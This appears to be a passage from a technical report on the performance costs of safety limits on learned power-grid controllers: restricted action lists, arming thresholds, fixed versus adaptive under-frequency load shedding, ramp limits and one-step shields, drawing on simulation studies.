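Every limit that makes a learned controller easier to approve also removes some of its options. A shorter action list takes less time to test, but it may omit the action that would have relieved an overload. Evidence on the resulting loss of performance is best for action lists, less complete for load shedding, and very limited for ramp limits and shields.

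### Shorter action lists

Van der Sar and colleagues tried four lists of substation layouts on their simulated 14-substation grid. The full list has 178 actions. A list of 133 leaves out layouts in which a busbar has only one connection or no line. In a list of 73, every busbar in use has at least two lines, so losing one line does not cut it off. The shortest list has nine actions of this kind, which another team had picked without documenting how.

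They gave each list to trained agents and to the search program that tries every listed action in simulation before each move. The results for the trained agents are averages over five training runs.

| Actions on the list | Search program: episodes completed | Search program: time per decision | Trained agent: episodes completed | Search program under attack: steps survived | Agent trained under attack: steps survived under attack |
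|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 178 | 100% | 488 ms | 75% | 9.6% | 6.2% |
| 133 | 100% | 370 ms | 79% | 9.0% | 5.7% |
| 73 | 98% | 210 ms | 54% | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| 9 | 19% | 32 ms | 27% | 9.9% | 6.9% |

Without attacks, cutting the list from 178 actions to 73 made the search program lose 2% of its episodes and more than halved its computing time. The trained agent lost much more, but the shorter list may not be the main reason. An agent with the same 73 actions but different training settings did better overall, and van der Sar and colleagues warn that the settings need to change when the number of actions does.

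The list of nine actions was clearly inadequate in calm conditions, but it may have failed because of which actions it left out, not just because it was short. With 133 actions available, the search program used 65 of them, at five substations, while the list of nine covers only three substations. The experiment tested only one list of nine, so it can't show whether a better choice of nine would have worked.

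No agent completed an episode when an opponent was disconnecting lines. Agents did slightly better with the nine-action list than with the others, which fits the idea that layouts chosen for robustness help when lines fail. The search program lasted about 67 hours with nine actions and 61 hours with 133, out of a possible 28 days.

These percentages don't carry over to larger grids. On the small grid, nine actions, or 5% of the full list, were too few. On a 36-substation grid, one competition team used 208 actions, about 0.3% of those available. One very large substation accounts for almost all the possible actions on that grid, so a list can probably omit most of them and still cover every place where a change is useful. A utility would have to repeat the experiment on a model of its own grid, with its own planned outages and voltage limits.

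### Arming thresholds and inputs

In the same simulations, the agent survived longer when it had to wait until a line was close to its limit. Van der Sar and colleagues also took an agent trained to act at 95% loading and changed the threshold after training. The agent survived 87% of the steps at its original threshold, 96% when it had to wait until 99%, and only 19% when it could act from 80%.

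Engineers could therefore have restricted this agent further without retraining it, but it performed much worse when given more freedom than it had in training. The same happened with the rule about returning to the reference layout. These are only two examples from one small grid, so the pattern may not hold on other grids.

Limiting the measurements an agent receives also did little harm to performance. An agent that received only the line loadings survived 96% of the steps, compared with 87% for one that also received power flows and the grid's layout. However, overloaded lines are almost the only danger in these tests, and a controller with only line loadings would have had no information about the high voltages in Spain. With different training settings, another set of inputs performed best.

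### Fixed blocks and adaptive load shedding

Fixed load-shedding blocks disconnect customers who could have stayed connected. In *AC-aware Optimization Framework for Under-Frequency Load Shedding*, Elsaadany, Ali and colleagues (2025) estimated this excess disconnection on a simulated grid with 285 generators and 1,648 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. They removed enough generation to create a 25% imbalance.

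The adaptive scheme still uses relays that act on frequency. Every few hours, a program uses a model of the grid's current condition to recalculate the relays' thresholds and the share of load that each stage sheds. The program cannot let any stage shed more than 7.5% of the load, and it must keep the thresholds at least 0.2 Hz apart and no higher than 59.5 Hz. It uses mathematical optimisation, not machine learning.

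| Simulated grid | Fixed scheme | Adaptive scheme | Adaptive scheme with a simpler grid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 21.9% of load shed, lowest frequency 58.65 Hz | 16.8% shed, lowest 58.75 Hz | 15.6% shed, failed |
| Half the inertia | 26.6% shed, lowest 58.33 Hz | 17.5% shed, lowest 58.49 Hz | 14.1% shed, failed |
| Half the inertia, and small-scale generation equal to 20% of load | Failed | Stable | Failed |

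On a grid with 10,000 MW of load, the fixed scheme would have disconnected about 510 MW more than the adaptive one in the normal case and about 920 MW more with half the inertia. In the third case, the fixed scheme did not stabilise frequency.

The fixed scheme was a reasonable baseline but not the best possible one. Elsaadany and colleagues added relays until it met NERC's load-shedding requirement, then checked that it could handle a 25% imbalance. They also gave it logic to keep exporting feeders connected. They did not search for the fixed settings that would shed the least load, so part of the difference comes from comparing an optimised scheme with an unoptimised one. The test also used the same size of imbalance that the program had chosen its settings for. A fairer test would include the best fixed settings for all three grids together, and imbalances of other sizes.

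The last column of the table shows the risk of cutting the margin too far. The program with the simpler model, which ignored the effect of voltage on demand, shed only 1.2 percentage points less than the successful version in the normal case, and frequency did not recover. The fixed scheme's extra 5 points were unnecessary in that case, but they gave it some protection against errors in the model.

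Simpler methods can provide some of the advantages that researchers claim for adaptive schemes. *AC Dynamics-aware Trajectory Optimization with Binary Enforcement for Adaptive UFLS Design* (2025) treats the tripping of exporting feeders, which can happen in Vermont, as a major drawback of conventional load shedding. A relay that checks the direction of power flow avoids this without optimisation or learning. Other adaptive schemes estimate the shortage from how fast frequency falls, but *Optimization-based Framework for Selecting Under-frequency Load Shedding Parameters* (2024) points out that noise in this measurement can make them shed too much or too little.

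### Learned load shedding

*Data-driven Under Frequency Load Shedding Using Reinforcement Learning* (Justin and Paternain, 2024) describes an agent trained under tight limits on a 68-bus test grid. The agent can shed load at only seven of the 33 load buses, in blocks of 5%, over at most four steps. For each state of the grid, a program checks whether frequency would stay between 59.5 and 60.5 Hz after a set of simulated faults, and the agent sheds load until it would. This is closer to planning than to the work of a relay, which responds after frequency has begun to fall.

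In Justin and Paternain's comparison, the agent made 56% of the unsafe states safe with no reward for safety and 92% with the highest reward, but at the highest reward it shed about twice as much load. The cap of 20% per bus may have made some of the remaining 8% impossible to solve, or the agent may have chosen badly. The comparison doesn't vary the cap, so it can't show which explanation is right. It also compares versions of one agent, so it doesn't measure the agent's advantage over fixed blocks.

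Older studies report large advantages, but over weak baselines. *A Data-driven Under Frequency Load Shedding Scheme in Power Systems* (2023) compared its scheme with a conventional one that sheds load in a single block, whereas real programmes have several stages. It sized the block for one event, the loss of a 350 MW generator, and then tested it with other imbalances and other amounts of inertia, so the block was sometimes the wrong size.

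*Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared a learned controller with relays that shed load when voltage is low. The relays succeeded in 0.75% of the tests on a two-area grid. No utility would knowingly install a scheme with that success rate, so either the relays had poor settings or the tests were far outside the conditions the relays were set for. Beating them is little evidence of how a learned controller would compare with a well-tuned scheme.

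### The price of a ramp limit

None of these experiments varies a ramp limit, but simple arithmetic gives the main cost. Suppose an area suddenly loses D megawatts of generation and its automatic generation control (AGC) can raise other plants by r megawatts a minute. The shortage shrinks steadily to zero over D/r minutes, so its average size is half of D. The energy that neighbouring areas have to supply in the meantime is:

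**missing energy = D² / (2r)**

If D is 300 MW and r is 60 MW a minute, this comes to 750 megawatt-minutes, or 12.5 MWh. The table compares this drawback of the limit with its benefit, which is that a wrong command can cause less change in three minutes.

| Ramp limit | Time to replace 300 MW | Energy from neighbours | Largest wrong change in three minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 MW a minute | 5 minutes | 12.5 MWh | 180 MW |
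| 30 MW a minute | 10 minutes | 25 MWh | 90 MW |
| 15 MW a minute | 20 minutes | 50 MWh | 45 MW |

Halving the limit halves the harm the controller can do when it goes wrong, but doubles the time the grid takes to recover when a plant fails. The right limit depends on how often each happens and how much harm each does.

A controller that can forecast demand can recover some of this loss without breaking the limit. Suppose demand climbs by 300 MW over ten minutes and the limit is 15 MW a minute. A controller that starts ramping when the climb begins has added only 150 MW by the end, so the area is 150 MW short. If it starts five minutes early, the area is 75 MW over when the climb begins and 75 MW short when it ends, which halves the largest error. If the forecast is wrong and demand stays flat, five minutes of early ramping leaves the area 75 MW over. Machine learning is well suited to this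 kind of forecasting, but forecasting demand doesn't help when a plant trips without warning.

### Shields that look one step ahead

A shield lowers performance when it blocks an action that would have been better than the fallback. Suppose a line is loaded to 97% of its limit, and the loading is rising by one percentage point every five minutes. Splitting both substations A and B would bring the loading down to 85%, but the controller can change only one substation per step. Splitting A alone would raise the loading to 103%, and splitting B alone would raise it to 104%.

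A shield with a limit of 98% blocks both moves, so the controller does nothing and the line is overloaded within 20 minutes. Without the shield, the line would have spent five minutes at about 103% and then dropped to about 85%. Grid2Op allows an agent ten minutes to fix an overload of that size, so this brief overload would have done no harm.

Even without a shield, a search program that looks only one step ahead misses the same opportunity, because splitting A looks worse than doing nothing. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2019) reports that a program of this kind tended to get stuck in bad layouts. This weakness doesn't always matter, since the similar program in the later tests by van der Sar and colleagues completed every episode. That is possibly because it acted only when a line was above 95% of its limit,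 which gave it fewer chances to move into a bad layout.

Engineers could approve the two splits as a single manoeuvre, with a higher loading limit for the five minutes in between. But if B's breaker stuck after A had split, the line would stay at 103%, and the controller might be unable to undo the first change in time. In the 2019 competition, an agent had to wait three steps, or 15 minutes, before changing the same substation again, while an overloaded line tripped after ten minutes. The reviewer would therefore have to test the manoeuvre stopped halfway, and in this example it might well fail that test.

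Planning towards a complete layout can improve an agent's performance. Van der Sar and colleagues describe an agent, HUGO, that stores the 500 layouts that most often made a simulated grid safe and moves towards one of them, often in several steps. On a 118-substation grid it survived 1,436 steps on average, compared with 1,160 for its predecessor. HUGO starts acting at a slightly lower loading than usual because it needs time for the extra moves. A list of target layouts also suits a reviewer who counts layouts instead of sequences of moves, although the intermediate layouts need testing too.

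Few direct measurements exist of how much a shield reduces performance. In Malik's outage test, the shield blocked the flat agent's action in about one step in seven, but Malik did not check how many of those blocks were mistakes. The only sign of a loss is on the large grid, where peak loading was 91% with the shield alone and 88% for the flat agent without one. Malik describes the shield-only agent in one place as a trained policy and in another as a source of random actions, so the difference may have nothing to do with the shield.

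A simulator makes the missing measurement fairly easy. Whenever the shield blocks an action, researchers can copy the simulation and carry out the blocked action in one copy and the fallback in the other. They can then run both for a few simulated hours and count how often the blocked action turns out better.

### Whether learning is still worth having

A neural network may seem to have little left to do if engineers must list the actions, write the arming rule and build a conventional scheme as a backup. The action-list experiment supports this objection. With the same 133 actions, the search program completed every episode and the trained agent completed 79%. The network is faster, but its speed gives no advantage when decisions are five minutes apart.

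Speed starts to matter when the search becomes more thorough. Suppose a program must apply the N-1 test to each of 240 actions on a grid with 59 lines, which takes 60 simulations per action. At ten milliseconds per simulation, checking every action takes 2.4 minutes on one computer. Checking all 28,680 possible pairs of actions takes almost five hours. If a neural network picks out the 20 most promising pairs, the program can check them in 12 seconds. A bad suggestion then wastes an opportunity but doesn't endanger the grid, because the program still accepts only actions that pass the simulations.

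One of the best agents in the 2019 competition worked much like this. It had a preselected set of actions and did nothing while every line was below 80% of its limit. Once any line reached 80%, a trained network suggested actions, which the agent tested in the simulator before choosing. Marot and colleagues scored the agent on a scale from 0, for doing nothing, to 100, for a program that knew the whole scenario in advance. It averaged about 72 over ten scenarios, while an agent based on expert rules and simulation averaged about 43.

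The program that set the 100-point mark chose only from combinations of 13 substation layouts and four switchable lines, yet it beat every competitor. Much of the available benefit in that competition therefore came from choosing and timing a few actions well, which a controller can still do when limited to a short list. Some of the remaining gap can't be closed, because no real controller has perfect information about the future.

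However, a very narrow range of actions can look better than it is. Another agent learned to use only two substations and completed all ten test scenarios. It later failed 11 times on a larger batch of scenarios, while the agent with more varied actions failed five times.

Learning can also help with settings that engineers can check in advance, such as arming levels. If the grid around the invented path can tolerate losing only 900 MW of generation, the scheme can arm just three units. With the remaining lines able to carry 1,400 MW, the owner then has to hold the flow to 1,900 MW. If a trained model predicts that those lines could carry 1,500 MW today, three units are enough at 2,000 MW, even if one breaker sticks. Engineers can check the prediction with a detailed simulation before anyone raises the flow. If the simulation confirms it, the owner can deliver 100 MW more in busy hours, and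 if not, the old table applies. The fast scheme stays conventional either way.

*A Corrective Frequency-Constrained Unit Commitment with Data-driven Estimation of Optimal UFLS* (2025) takes a similar approach to a Spanish island grid. It estimates from data how much load shedding would be needed after a generator fails, and uses the estimates to schedule generation with a looser reserve requirement. It then simulates every possible outage on a sample day with the island's existing fixed relays. Frequency fell below 48 Hz less often than with standard scheduling. The relays needed no change, so nobody would have to approve a learned controller that acts within a second.

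Ordinary optimisation might work as well as a trained network in several of these cases. Elsaadany and colleagues' program took about four minutes to calculate new relay settings for the normal grid, fast enough for settings that change every few hours. Training a network makes more sense where the calculation is too slow to repeat, or where the answer depends on something engineers can't calculate directly, such as tomorrow's demand.

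The objection is strongest for combinations of actions that nobody listed. Finding such combinations is one of the main attractions of learning, but a controller restricted to a fixed list can't use them in service. Engineers can recover part of this benefit by letting a program search freely in simulation and adding its best discoveries to the list after review. That may help with the next similar event, but the controller can't improvise during the current one.

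Disturbances that nobody studied are even harder to handle, and removing the limits would not solve the problem, because an agent trained in a simulator has no experience of failures that the simulator leaves out. Under attack, agents with 178 actions completed no more episodes than agents with nine.

In the Iberian blackout, a learned controller limited to the load-shedding scheme's actions could have chosen which customers to disconnect and when, but it could not have switched on a reactor to lower the voltage.
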